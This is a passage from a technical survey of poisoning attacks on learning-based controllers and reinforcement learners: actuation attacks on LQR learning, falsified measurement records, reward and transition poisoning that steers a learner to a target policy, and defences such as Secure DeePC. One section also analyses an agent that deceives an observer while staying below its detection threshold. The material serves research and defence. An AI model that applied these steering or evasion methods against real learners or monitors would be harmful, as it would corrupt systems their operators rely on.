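An attacker can use the same method against a defender who is still learning to control the system. Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues studied this version first, in *Poisoning Actuation Attacks Against the Learning of an Optimal Controller* (2024), which introduced the algorithm and tested it in simulations. The proof of convergence came in the later work.

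Here the learner looks for a gain $N$, with $u=Nx$, that minimises the integral of $x^\top Qx+u^\top Mu$. The attacker adds the input $a=Lx$ while the learner gathers data. The learner then computes $N=-M^{-1}B_u^\top Z$ from

$$(A+B_aL)^\top Z+Z(A+B_aL)+Q-ZB_uM^{-1}B_u^\top Z=0 .$$

This problem is easier for the steerer. If the attacker can only push the system in directions the controller can also push it, the equation has a positive definite solution for every $L$. A best deception then exists for any positive penalty and any target, however far the target is from the natural gain.

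In a one-state example, let $A=1$, which makes the system unstable without control, and set all the other constants to 1. An undisturbed learner finds $N=-2.41$, and the state decays at rate 1.41. Suppose the attacker wants it to learn $N=-0.5$ instead. Solving the equation gives $L=-1.75$, so the attacker *stabilises* the system during the learning phase. The learner observes a system that decays at rate 0.75 without control, so it learns to apply only a little. When the attacker withdraws, the state grows at rate $1-0.5=0.5$. The system is stable while the learner collects data, so the attack would be hard to notice in time. *Analysis and Mitigation of Data injection Attacks against Data-Driven Control* (Anand, 2025) shows that an attacker can also teach an operator an unstable gain by falsifying sensor readings.

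### An intruder who suspects deception

An observer who knows how a system normally behaves can test for deception statistically. In *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study an agent that distorts its own movements so that an observer draws false conclusions from them, for instance about its goals. The observer knows the agent's dynamics, sees the whole state, and knows the pattern of the deceptive input. At each step, it computes the ratio of the observed trajectory's likelihood under this pattern to its likelihood under honest behaviour. It concludes that the agent is deceptive if the ratio reaches 99, and honest if the ratio falls to about 0.01. These thresholds keep both error rates within 1% when the agent follows the pattern either in full or not at all.

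The agent can choose an intermediate intensity. In the 20-step example, deception reaches full strength at an intensity of 0.5. In 20,000 simulated runs at 0.04, the observer had less than a 2% chance of detecting the deception at any given step. Kim and colleagues' mathematical guarantee is much weaker, ensuring only that the chance of detection at 0.04 stays below 90%. In the run they plot for several intensities, the ratio crossed the upper threshold at 0.2 and above.

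The detection rate is low partly because the test compares honest behaviour only with full-strength deception, and weak deception is closer to honest behaviour. If the agent applies a fraction $\theta$ of the full pattern, the average evidence of deception from each step is proportional to $2\theta-1$. This is negative below half strength, so a longer recording makes the observer more confident that the agent is honest. An observer who also tested for weaker patterns would probably detect the deception more often.

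The intruder in the control problem is worse off than this observer because it doesn't know $A$, so it can't compare the data with normal behaviour. But it could learn what is normal from a published model of the aircraft or from recordings made before the deception began, and a strong deception would then stand out. In the one-state system, for example, a defender who wanted to induce a gain of 0.02 would have to make the state decay 50 times as fast as normal.

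While $\Lambda$ stays fixed, an intruder that reads the defender's extra input still cannot tell how much of a movement comes from the system and how much from the input, because the input is always the same multiple of the state. If the intruder also knew $B_u$, it could subtract the defender's contribution and recover $A$. The intruder could also learn something from a change in $\Lambda$ during the recording, which gives the defender a reason to keep $\Lambda$ constant.

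### An intruder who keeps learning

Switching the deception off changes the dynamics, and an intruder who is still gathering data can learn from the change. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who first observes a plant, then takes it over, and may keep estimating its dynamics during the attack.

*Adaptive Mitigation of Insider Threats via Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes how a learner can cope with dynamics that switch without warning. The learner computes an initial gain from the mixed data and refines it when clean data arrive. The method assumes that the gain learned under one set of dynamics also stabilises the next. If the deception succeeds, the intruder's gain satisfies this assumption, because the defender chose a target that leaves the real system stable.

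The benefit of the deception can then disappear quickly. Take the intruder with $R=0.5$ that has learned a gain of 0.2, and suppose it uses *policy iteration*, which estimates the value of the current attack and then computes a better one from that estimate. On the real system, the value $P$ of its current attack satisfies

$$2(-1+0.2)P+1-0.5\times0.2^2=0,$$

so $P\approx0.61$ and the next gain is $P/R\approx1.2$. One round of learning on clean data is enough to destabilise the system. The defender could leave the deception running to prevent this, but it would then pay for the extra feedback indefinitely, and the intruder's attack would be the best one against the system as it now is.

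Other defences aim to stop the intruder from learning the dynamics instead of leading it to a chosen attack. In *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems* (2021), the defender is still learning to control the system. It camouflages the dynamics by coupling them to nonlinear functions that vary over time, which misleads an eavesdropper without making the defender's learning less accurate.

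*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker that needs an accurate model of the plant to avoid detection. The attacker first observes the plant, then sends harmful inputs to the actuators and fake sensor readings to the controller. In the one-state case, the real plant follows $X_{k+1}=\alpha X_k+U_k+W_k$, where $U_k$ is the control input and $W_k$ is random noise. The attacker generates the fake readings $V_k$ from the same equation, using its own estimate $\hat\alpha$ and fresh noise. The controller has the true value of $\alpha$, so it predicts each reading and subtracts the prediction from the reading it receives. The remainder should be only noise, but during an attack it also contains $(\hat\alpha-\alpha)V_k$.

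The controller checks whether the variance of this remainder is within a tolerance $\delta$ of its normal value. Over a long attack, the extra variance is $(\hat\alpha-\alpha)^2$ times the average of $V_k^2$. If that average is 2 and $\delta=0.1$, the controller catches an attacker whose estimate is off by more than about 0.22. Khojasteh and colleagues show that the controller can reduce the attacker's chance of staying hidden by adding a suitable signal to its ordinary input during the learning phase, whatever learning algorithm the attacker uses. They assume that the attacker sees both the sensor readings and the control inputs, so the signal need not be secret. The controller also needs no target policy and no knowledge of the attacker's objective. However, it has to detect the attack and shut the plant down, whereas a defender who steers the intruder to a mild attack can keep the system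 running.

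## Falsified measurement records in data-driven control

A steerer who can't alter a physical system may still be able to falsify the record of how it behaved. The system runs normally while its operator, the learner, collects data. The steerer then changes the stored measurements, and the learner uses them to design a controller for the system they describe, which differs from the real one. In the last section, by contrast, the intruder saw accurate measurements of a system that the defender had altered.

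### From a record to a controller

The system follows $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$, and the learner doesn't know $A$ or $B$. It applies varied inputs and records them along with the resulting states. The inputs form the columns of a matrix $U_0$, the states form the columns of $X_0$, and the states one step later form the columns of $X_1$. If there is no noise and the record hasn't been falsified, then $X_1=AX_0+BU_0$.

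The indirect route estimates $A$ and $B$ from this equation by least squares, then solves the Riccati equation for the feedback gain. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, also describe a direct route that skips the model. It relies on the fact that in a linear system any weighted sum of recorded steps is itself a step the system could take. To evaluate a gain $K$, the learner looks for weights $G$ with

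$$X_0G=I,\qquad U_0G=K .$$

Each column of $G$ holds weights that combine the recorded steps into a single step, which starts from a unit state and uses the input $K$ would apply there. Applying the same weights to the later states gives $X_1G=A+BK$, the closed-loop matrix. The learner can therefore search for such a $G$ that makes $X_1G$ stable, and take $K=U_0G$.

Suppose $A=1.2$ and $B=1$, the state starts at 1, and the inputs are 0 and then 1. The recorded states are 1, 1.2 and 2.44. To evaluate $K=-0.7$, the learner adds 1.84 times the first step to $-0.7$ times the second. This gives a state of 1, an input of $-0.7$ and a next state of 0.5. The gain therefore halves a deviation at each step, which agrees with $A+BK=1.2-0.7=0.5$.

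Such weights exist for every $K$ only if the inputs vary enough, as they did in the two steps above. If the inputs can steer every part of the state, passing a standard test on the inputs alone guarantees in advance that the weights exist, but the test requires at least $(m+1)n+m$ steps for $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) proves that when the weights exist, the direct route can produce every stabilising gain. On a simulated chemical reactor, the paper's direct solution to the linear-quadratic problem differed from the Riccati solution by about $10^{-7}$. Skipping the model therefore does not protect a learner from false data.

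### A truthful record of another system

Suppose the steerer replaces the states 1, 1.2 and 2.44 with 1, 0.2 and 1.04. A system with $A=0.2$ would have produced these states under the same inputs, so the false record is internally consistent. With cost weights of 1, the learner computes $K\approx-0.10$, which would shrink a deviation to about 10% of its size at each step if $A$ were 0.2. On the real system, this gain lets deviations grow by about 10% a step.

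Random errors do much less harm. De Persis and Tesi added random errors of up to 0.01 to the reactor's recorded states, and their method consistently returned stabilising gains. With errors around 0.1 it still did so in more than half of the runs, although their theorem guarantees success only for errors of about 0.0001. They also show that an error's pattern matters more than its size. Errors are dangerous when they fit a different system, but errors that follow the real system's dynamics, $w_{k+1}=Aw_k$, do no harm however large they are, because the falsified states are then another trajectory the real system could have followed.

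### Steering the learner to a chosen gain

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, King, Do and Chen (2023) study a steerer who wants the learner to adopt a particular gain $K^\dagger$. The learner takes the indirect route in continuous time. The steerer knows the learner's whole procedure and alters only the recorded states. The altered states would no longer match the recorded costs, so King and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the cost matrices $Q$ and $R$.

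The steerer needs a false dynamics matrix $\tilde A$ for which $K^\dagger$ is optimal, as close as possible to the matrix the learner would have estimated from clean data. The conditions are

$$\tilde A^\top P+P(\tilde A+BK^\dagger)+Q=0,\qquad RK^\dagger=-B^\top P,\qquad P\succeq0 ,$$

where $x^\top Px$ is the total future cost from state $x$. The first condition multiplies two unknowns, $\tilde A$ and $P$, so it is *bilinear*. The corresponding conditions were linear for the steerer who edited only rewards, because it couldn't change the dynamics.

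The problem is not convex because it multiplies two unknown matrices together. For example, the pairs $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,2)$ both satisfy $xy=1$, but their midpoint $(1.25,\,1.25)$ has a product of 1.56. A solver can therefore get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The problem becomes convex when either matrix is held fixed, so King and colleagues improve the two in turn. The result is approximate. Their method also minimises the change in the dynamics matrix, so another false record with the same effect might be closer to the true one.

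The conditions rule out some targets. Multiplying the second condition on the right by $B$ gives $-RK^\dagger B=B^\top PB$, which must be symmetric and positive semidefinite. With one state and $B>0$, this excludes every positive gain, as it did for the steerer who edited only rewards. With several inputs, the symmetry requirement alone excludes most gains.

In a test on a random system with four state variables and two inputs, all eight entries of the learned gain came within 0.14 of the target, and the real system took much longer to settle. The false dynamics differed a lot from the true ones, and one entry of the matrix rose from 0.11 to 2.57. A second test used a car's active suspension, with a target gain that would suit a much softer spring. One entry moved from $-0.31$ to $-1.70$, close to its target of $-1.74$. Another should have risen from 30.52 to 32.1 but reached only 30.8, and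 a third moved slightly the wrong way. The learner reached only part of the target and the car took only slightly longer to settle, though King and colleagues count this as a success.

### A design that is stable only on paper

A steerer who only wants to destabilise the real system needs to know much less. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) assume a steerer who has the recorded inputs and states but knows neither the system nor the design method. The steerer knows only that the learner will choose a linear feedback gain that stabilises whatever system the record describes.

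If the false records fit a system with $A+\delta I$ in place of $A$, then for any gain, each eigenvalue of the apparent closed loop equals the corresponding real one plus $\delta$. The learner picks a gain that keeps the apparent eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude. If $|\delta|\ge2$, every real eigenvalue then has magnitude above 1, so the real system is unstable whichever such gain the learner picks.

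The one-state system shows why 2 is the threshold. Its real closed loop, $1.2+K$, is stable for gains between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$. With $\delta=-2$ the system appears to have $A=-0.8$, so the learner picks a gain between $-0.2$ and $1.8$, none of which stabilises the real system. The earlier false record had $\delta=-1$, and any gain between $-1.2$ and $-0.2$ would have stabilised both systems. The learner failed there because it picked the gain that minimised its cost function, and a more cautious design would have kept the real system stable. Digge and colleagues prove that no uniform shift smaller than 2 defeats every stabilising gain, though they suggest that a smaller shift in selected directions might be enough.

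They tested this on a 15-step record from De Persis and Tesi's reactor, which has four state variables and two inputs and is unstable without control. With $\delta=-2$, the solver found a gain that made the apparent closed loop settle to rest but made the real one diverge exponentially. The result was the same when they added random measurement errors of up to 0.05.

The false record starts from the same state as the true trajectory but diverges from it exponentially, at a rate set by the largest eigenvalue magnitude of $A-2I$. For this reactor the rate is about 1.58 per step, which multiplies a difference roughly 600-fold over 14 steps. If the file contains separate one-step experiments instead of one continuous run, the difference doesn't accumulate and stays proportional to the state.

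### What a learner can conclude from doubtful data

A learner that knows a limit on the falsification can look for one gain that stabilises every system consistent with the record and that limit. In the one-state case with $B=1$, suppose the record and the limit together imply that $A$ is between 0.2 and 1.2. Any gain between $-1.2$ and $-0.2$ then works for the whole range. If the range is 2 or more wide, no single gain does. *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (Kaminaga and Sasahara, 2025) gives an efficiently computable test for the general case. It determines whether one gain stabilises every compatible system under a common measure of stability, and it finds the gain if there is one. The test is exact for ordinary disturbances and measurement noise.

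Without such a limit, the learner can conclude much less. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) assumes that the inputs and some of the sensor records are in protected storage, while a steerer may have changed the other sensor records in any way. The learner knows which records are protected, but not the system's dynamics or how each sensor reading depends on the state.

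Under these assumptions, the learner can't tell from the dataset alone whether anyone has falsified it. Suppose an unprotected file lists a cart's speed at every step. The sensor might measure speed and the file might be unaltered, or the sensor might measure speed plus position and someone might have subtracted the position. Both histories produce the same file, so any test that uses only the file must give the same result for both. To detect falsification, the learner therefore needs outside information, such as knowledge of what each sensor measures or a stretch of data known to be clean.

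The unprotected records also don't help the learner narrow down which system it is dealing with. The learner can never rule out a system that fits the protected data, because falsification could explain any difference between that system's predictions and the unprotected records.

Unprotected records therefore can't improve a worst-case guarantee. The set of possible systems is the same with or without them, so a learner that wants the best worst-case result loses nothing by ignoring them. This argument assumes the steerer can falsify these records without limit. A learner that considers falsification unlikely, or knows a limit on it as in Kaminaga and Sasahara's case, may still gain from using all the data.

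Finally, even if the real system is safe, the dataset can't guarantee that an output with an unprotected record will stay within a safety limit. Suppose the cart's second sensor reads speed plus $\alpha$ times position. This system fits the protected data equally well for every value of $\alpha$, but if the cart is away from position zero, a large enough $\alpha$ puts the reading outside its limit. Shinohara and colleagues therefore advise operators to protect the records of every output that has a hard safety limit.

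### Recovering the record with Secure DeePC

These limits all concern stored data. A learner with trustworthy live measurements can do better, and Shinohara and colleagues use such measurements in a method called *Secure DeePC*.

The method builds on *data-enabled predictive control*, or DeePC. A predictive controller plans its inputs for the next $T_f$ steps, applies the first one, then plans again. *Model predictive control*, the usual version, predicts the results with a model, while DeePC uses weighted sums of recorded stretches. It chooses the weights so that the first $T_p$ steps of the sum match the system's most recent $T_p$ steps, and the next $T_f$ steps, which form the plan, are as good as possible within the limits. In Schoellig and colleagues' example of a vehicle on flat ground, DeePC matched a controller with the exact model once the record had 51 steps, but found no solution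 with a much shorter record.

Secure DeePC starts by planning with only the protected records. It enforces the limits on the inputs and the protected outputs, and ignores the targets and limits for the other outputs. It also adds a small random signal to each input so the live data soon varies enough to learn from. It keeps the planned inputs far enough inside their limits to leave room for this signal.

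Once the live inputs have varied enough, the controller reconstructs the doubtful records. It fits a matrix $F$ such that

$$y_U(k)=F\,\zeta(k),$$

where $y_U(k)$ contains the live readings of the sensors with unprotected records, and $\zeta(k)$ contains the inputs and protected outputs of the previous $T_p$ steps. Such a matrix exists if the protected outputs are enough to determine the state, because the state determines all the other outputs. The controller then applies $F$ to the old inputs and protected outputs, which gives the readings that the other sensors must have produced at the time. Only the first $T_p$ steps are missing, since they have no earlier data to start from. Subtracting the reconstructed readings from the stored ones also reveals what the steerer changed.

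The controller then switches to ordinary DeePC with the reconstructed record, and enforces the targets and limits for all outputs.

Shinohara and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the controller performs as well as model predictive control with an exact model after a finite time, and respects the same limits. The proof requires that:

- the system is linear and free of noise, and its inputs can steer every part of the state;
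- the protected outputs determine the state, and $T_p$ is at least the number of state variables;
- the stored inputs after the first $T_p$ steps vary enough for DeePC;
- the live measurements are truthful;
- the planning problem has a solution at the switch and at every later step.

The last condition is an assumption about how the run turns out. Before the switch, outputs with unprotected records can exceed their limits, so the system could reach a state from which no permitted plan exists.

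The test used a simulated cart balancing an inverted pendulum. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but the steerer had falsified the unprotected record of the cart's speed by subtracting the position from it. With the false record, ordinary DeePC diverged in all 20 trials, each from a different starting position. A controller that used only the protected records followed its targets well but exceeded the speed limit. Secure DeePC exceeded the limit slightly at the start, then met all the limits after the switch. The live inputs are varied enough after at most 39 steps, or 3.9 seconds, according to the paper's formula.

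In this test the random signal was at most 0.0001, while the input limit was 5. Such a small signal is enough when measurements are exact, but noise on a real machine would probably mask it. Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge that noise generally prevents an exact reconstruction. They leave that case to future work, along with the case where the steerer can also falsify live measurements.

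## Changing rewards and transitions while the learner acts

When a learner gathers its own data, its actions determine what it sees next. The steerer alters the feedback as it arrives, since there is no finished dataset to edit as in the batch case. After each of the learner's actions, the steerer can change the reward, the next state, or both. For instance, someone who controls the demand for a shop's goods can change how the shop's stock moves from one day to the next. Each alteration uses some of the steerer's resources, so the total used depends on how long the steerer has to keep making them.

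In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study a steerer that knows the true rewards and transitions but not the learner's algorithm. The steerer designs an altered environment in which the target policy is optimal and draws all the learner's feedback from that environment.

### Which policies the target has to beat

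Let $\rho(\pi)$ be the long-run average reward per step of policy $\pi$. For a learner that discounts, $\rho$ is the discounted total times $1-\gamma$. In the altered environment, the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ must satisfy $\rho(\pi^\dagger)\ge\rho(\pi)+\varepsilon$ for every other policy $\pi$ that picks one fixed action in each state. With 20 states and two actions per state, there are 1,048,575 such policies.

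Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the steerer only has to check the target's *neighbours*, which differ from it in a single state. In this example there are 20. Write $\pi^\dagger_{s,a}$ for the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_{s,a}$ for the share of time this neighbour spends in $s$. Then

$$\rho(\pi^\dagger)-\rho(\pi^\dagger_{s,a})=\mu_{s,a}\,\big[V(s)-Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are values under the target policy. If every neighbour does worse than the target, every off-target action has a lower Q-value than the target action. Any policy that differs from the target in several states can then switch one of them back without losing anything. Repeating this leads to a neighbour, which is already worse by $\varepsilon$.

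The same formula shows how far the steerer must lower the reward for each off-target action if it leaves all the other rewards alone:

$$\chi(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\rho(\pi^\dagger_{s,a})-\rho(\pi^\dagger)+\varepsilon}{\mu_{s,a}}\right\}.$$

In the two-state example from the batch case, staying gives 1 and moving gives 0. If each action has the opposite effect 5% of the time, the target, always moving, scores 0. A neighbour that stays in the first state spends 95% of its time there and scores 0.95. For the target to beat this neighbour by a margin of 0.1, the steerer must lower the reward for staying by $1.05/0.95\approx1.105$, to $-0.105$.

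If the steerer may also raise the rewards for moving, no single reward has to change by more than 0.553, but this approach is much less efficient in live learning.

### Bounds on the cost

For a steerer that changes only rewards, an earlier version of the work, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), gives simple bounds for learners that maximise average reward:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\max_{s,a}\chi(s,a)\;\le\;\|\hat R-R\|_p\;\le\;\|\chi\|_p .$$

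The number $\alpha$ describes *mixing*, or how quickly the learner's earlier states stop affecting its later ones. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. When $\alpha$ is small, the effects of one action last a long time, so a small change in reward can add up to a large change in value. The factor $1-\gamma$ had this role in Ma's bounds for stored data. In the noisy two-state example, $\alpha=0.1$, so the lower and upper bounds on the largest single change are 0.055 and 1.105. The true minimum is 0.553.

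A steerer that changes transitions as well pays

$$C_r\,|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|+C_p\sum_{s'}|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)|$$

for each state-action pair, and its total cost is a norm of these amounts. It may not cut any transition probability below a fraction $\delta$ of its original value, which keeps every state reachable. Any successful manipulation then costs at least

$$\frac{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta\alpha}{2/C_r+\gamma\,\mathrm{sp}(V)/C_p}\;\max_{s,a}\chi_0(s,a),$$

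where $\chi_0$ is $\chi$ without the margin and $\mathrm{sp}(V)$ is the difference between the best and worst state values under the target policy. A large difference makes transitions a powerful tool, because sending the learner to a bad state instead of a good one then hurts it a lot.

The upper bound comes from a construction that makes off-target actions worse in two stages. The steerer first redirects them from the best states to the worst one, as long as this costs less than lowering the reward. Redirecting from state $s'$ is cheaper when

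$$\gamma\,C_r\,\big[V(s')-V_{\min}\big]>2C_p .$$

It then lowers the rewards to close whatever gap remains.

This bound also depends on *reach times*. To lower a neighbour's score by $\varepsilon$, the off-target action needs a Q-value lower by $\varepsilon/\mu_{s,a}$. An action in a rarely visited state hardly affects the average, so its Q-value must be much lower. Changing the transitions also changes how often the neighbour returns to $s$. But after the off-target action, the neighbour follows the target policy until it returns to $s$, which takes at most $D$ steps on average, where $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states under the target. Without discounting, a gap of $\varepsilon(1+D)$ is therefore always enough.

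As with stored data, changing rewards alone can always produce the target, but changing transitions alone sometimes can't. In the two-state example, a learner that always moves gets a reward of 0 wherever it goes, so no change in the transitions makes moving better than staying.

### Why the steerer needn't know the algorithm

If the steerer changes the rewards for target actions, it has to keep changing them after the learner has adopted those actions. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore require that target actions keep their true rewards and transitions. The steerer then intervenes only when the learner deviates, and any learner that does well in the altered environment will rarely deviate.

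The argument uses the learner's *regret* after $T$ steps, $T\rho^*-\sum_t r_t$, where $\rho^*$ is the best possible score in the environment it sees. This is the target's score. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward, relative to this average, from starting in $s$ and following the target. By the formula for neighbours, an off-target action lowers the learner's prospects by at least $\eta=\varepsilon/\mu_{\max}$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest $\mu_{s,a}$. At each step, therefore,

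$$\mathbb E[r_t]-\rho^*+\mathbb E[V(s_{t+1})]\;\le\;\mathbb E[V(s_t)]-\eta\,\Pr\big(a_t\ne\pi^\dagger(s_t)\big).$$

Adding up all $T$ steps cancels every $V$ except the first and the last. If $N_T$ is the number of off-target actions, this leaves

$$\frac{\mathbb E[N_T]}{T}\;\le\;\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon\,T}\Big(\mathbb E[\text{Regret}_T]+2\max_s|V(s)|\Big).$$

The learner's algorithm matters only through its regret. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the share of off-target actions and the steerer's average cost both go to zero. The steerer's average cost is therefore lower with an efficient learner than with a poor one.

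Suppose the learner in the two-state example has a regret of $10\sqrt T$. At most 95,000 of its first million actions are off-target, or 9.5%, and at most 0.95% of its first 100 million are. At 1.105 per off-target action, the steerer's changes over the first million steps total at most about 105,000. The edit that seemed smaller changes every reward by 0.553, which would total 553,000 over the same period.

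The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. UCRL, a standard low-regret algorithm, has a published worst-case regret bound much larger than $10\sqrt T$. Using that bound, the limit on the share of off-target actions in this example drops below 100% only after about 18 million steps.

### What the simulations found

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their method on a four-state chain and a nine-state navigation task, each with two actions per state. An action worked as intended 90% of the time and otherwise led to a random state. They weighted changes to rewards by $C_r=3$ and changes to transitions by $C_p=1$. With these weights and $\gamma=0.99$, redirecting the learner from one state to another takes a smaller weighted change than lowering its reward when the two states differ in value by more than about 0.67.

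Before live learning, changing rewards and transitions together could cost much less than changing either alone. On the chain, changing only the transitions became impossible at margins above 0.75. The joint method could also cost much less than a version that left target actions alone, but it took far longer to compute:

| What the steerer changes | Computing time, 4 states | Computing time, 100 states |
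|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions | 3.09 s | 127 s |
| Both | 8.35 s | 273 s |
| Both, for off-target actions only | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

The last problem is convex and splits into a separate small problem for each off-target action. The general transition and joint problems are not convex, so Rakhsha and colleagues solved them with a heuristic that may miss the smallest manipulation that works.

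In live learning, the order of the two versions reversed. With a margin of 0.1, the version that left target actions unchanged made the learner follow the target at low cost, while the total cost of the unrestricted version grew in proportion to time. Against UCRL, the share of off-target actions and the average cost both kept falling. Against *Q-learning*, which updates a table of Q-values after every step, both levelled off because the learner took a random action 0.1% of the time throughout.

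### A limit on each change

An alarm or a fixed range of possible rewards may limit how much the steerer can change the reward at each step. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies a Q-learner whose rewards the steerer can change by at most $\Delta$ per step. If the learner keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks suitably, its Q-values end up within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, whatever changes the steerer makes.

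This gives a limit below which steering fails. Let $g$ be the largest gap, over all states, between the true Q-values of the best action and the target action. The steerer can lower one by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and raise the other by the same amount, so it fails if $\Delta$ is below

$$\Delta_2=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

A smaller threshold, $\Delta_1$, has the same formula but replaces $g$ with the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. Below $\Delta_1$, the learner still finds the truly optimal policy. Between the two thresholds, the steerer may disturb the learner but can't make it keep to the target.

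Above a third threshold,

$$\Delta_3=\frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2},$$

steering is always possible. The construction is the one behind Ma's upper bound for stored data, with each Q-value shifted by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five states, with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. The steerer wants the learner to push against the wall in the leftmost state and move right everywhere else. In this chain, $\Delta_1=\Delta_2=0.0069$ and $\Delta_3=0.132$. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\Delta_3$ is always 19 times $\Delta_2$, and the theorems do not settle what happens between them. Every type of steering they tested on the chain succeeded at $\Delta=0.1$, so $\Delta_3$ is higher than necessary here.

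The noise-free two-state example has $g=1$, so $\Delta_2=0.05$ and $\Delta_3=0.95$. A steerer that always applies the same change to the same action succeeds once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.5, because raising the reward for moving by 0.5 and lowering the reward for staying by 0.5 makes the two rewards equal. To stop changing rewards once the learner complies, the steerer can only lower the reward for staying, which requires $\Delta$ to exceed 1. A limit on the size of each change may therefore force the steerer to keep changing rewards indefinitely.

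### Following the learner's estimates

A fixed scheme can work in the long run but still be extremely slow. In the chain, the learner has to visit the leftmost state before it can learn what to do there, but the steerer is teaching it to move right everywhere else. Suppose the learner starts next to the goal and explores 10% of the time, with half of those moves going left. The expected time to get one state further left is 20 steps at first, then 400, then 7,620. Getting three states to the left takes about 8,000 steps on average, and a fourth takes about 145,000 more. The expected time grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

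A steerer that can see the learner's Q-values can lead the learner directly to each target state. Zhang and colleagues' *Fast Adaptive Attack* begins with the target state farthest from the starting state. It temporarily teaches the learner a route to that state, teaches the target action there, and then moves on to the next target state without undoing the target actions it has already taught.

To teach an action, the steerer works out what the learner's next update will do. Q-learning replaces $Q(s,a)$ with

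$$(1-\beta)\,Q(s,a)+\beta\big[r+\text{change}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the learner has just moved left, and the update would give that action a value of 0.1 without interference, while moving right has a value of 0.8. To raise the value of moving left to 0.9 at $\beta=0.5$, the steerer adds $0.8/0.5=1.6$ to the reward.

If $\Delta$ is large enough for every such change, the expected number of steps at which the learner's policy still differs from the target is at most

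$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-e}+\frac{|A|}{1-e}\left(\frac{|A|}{e}\right)^{k}D_e .$$

Here $k$ is the number of states in which the steerer cares what the learner does, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, $e$ is the exploration rate, and $D_e$ is the longest expected travel time between two states by the best route. In grid worlds with suitably short episodes, the expression is polynomial in the number of states as long as $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. It grows exponentially with $k$, so the theorem covers a steerer that cares about a few states, but not one that wants to dictate a whole policy.

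In the five-state chain, the fixed scheme at $\Delta=0.2$ left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The adaptive scheme at $\Delta=1$ reduced this to 30.4 steps, and a version refined by reinforcement learning reduced it to 13. The larger limit explains only a little of the difference, because the best fixed schemes improved only slightly as $\Delta$ rose. In chains of three to twelve states, with $\Delta=2$ for all schemes, the number of off-target steps grew exponentially with the number of states for fixed schemes and linearly for adaptive ones. These results are the clearest evidence so far of how much a steerer gains by anticipating each step of learning instead of only its outcome.

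At $\Delta=0.1$, however, the advantage disappeared. The experiments also used a learning rate of 0.9, at which a single altered reward almost overwrites the old estimate. At a rate of 0.01, the reward would have to change 90 times as much to shift a Q-value by the same amount. A learner that averages over many observations is therefore much harder to steer this way.

Finding an adaptive scheme by trial and error was also difficult. Reinforcement learning that didn't start from the hand-designed scheme never taught all the target actions, probably because it rarely reached the more remote target states.

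### When actions share features

The methods so far assume a separate reward for each state and action. When actions share features, a convex program by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues identifies the targets that can be taught only by changing the rewards too much. The program searches for rewards that fit the learner's features, leave the target actions' rewards unchanged, and give the target a positive margin.

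Suppose a learner assumes that reward equals a constant times a single feature, which is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the alternative. The true rewards are also 0.5 and 1. As long as the target action gives 0.5, the learner infers that the alternative gives 1. Even if the steerer reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner tries the alternative, any positive estimate of the constant still makes the alternative look twice as good. To make the target look better, the steerer has to make the estimate negative, which means falsifying the target's reward at every step.

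Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the program on three simulated control tasks. They first trained a neural network to describe each task in terms of suitable features, and the program's classification of the same task varied between training runs. For each task they collected 100 descriptions classified as vulnerable and 100 classified as robust. Steering made the learner adopt the target in 97–100% of the vulnerable cases and failed to do so in 88–93% of the robust ones. Robustness here depends on the learner's features as well as the task, and the guarantee applies to the learned description, not necessarily to the original task.

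### Steerers with less knowledge or control

A steerer that doesn't know the environment has to learn about it while the learner is training. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for steering a series of learners when the steerer knows neither the environment nor their algorithms and sees only their actions. The method provably performs nearly as well as the best method with full knowledge. It explores first and then attacks, and Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) point out in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* that it is hard to decide when to switch.

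Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage method for steering without full knowledge. Its total cost is of order $T^{3/4}$ under several conditions on the data and on the learner, which must be similar to UCRL. With full knowledge, the total cost is about $\sqrt T$ against a learner whose regret grows at that rate. Over 100 million steps, ignoring constants, the total cost is 1,000,000 without full knowledge and 10,000 with it.

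Li and colleagues avoid separate stages by improving the manipulation while the learner trains. Their steerer knows only which states can follow each action. With probability $\delta_{s,a}$ it replaces the true next state with one drawn at random from these, so the learner sees the transitions

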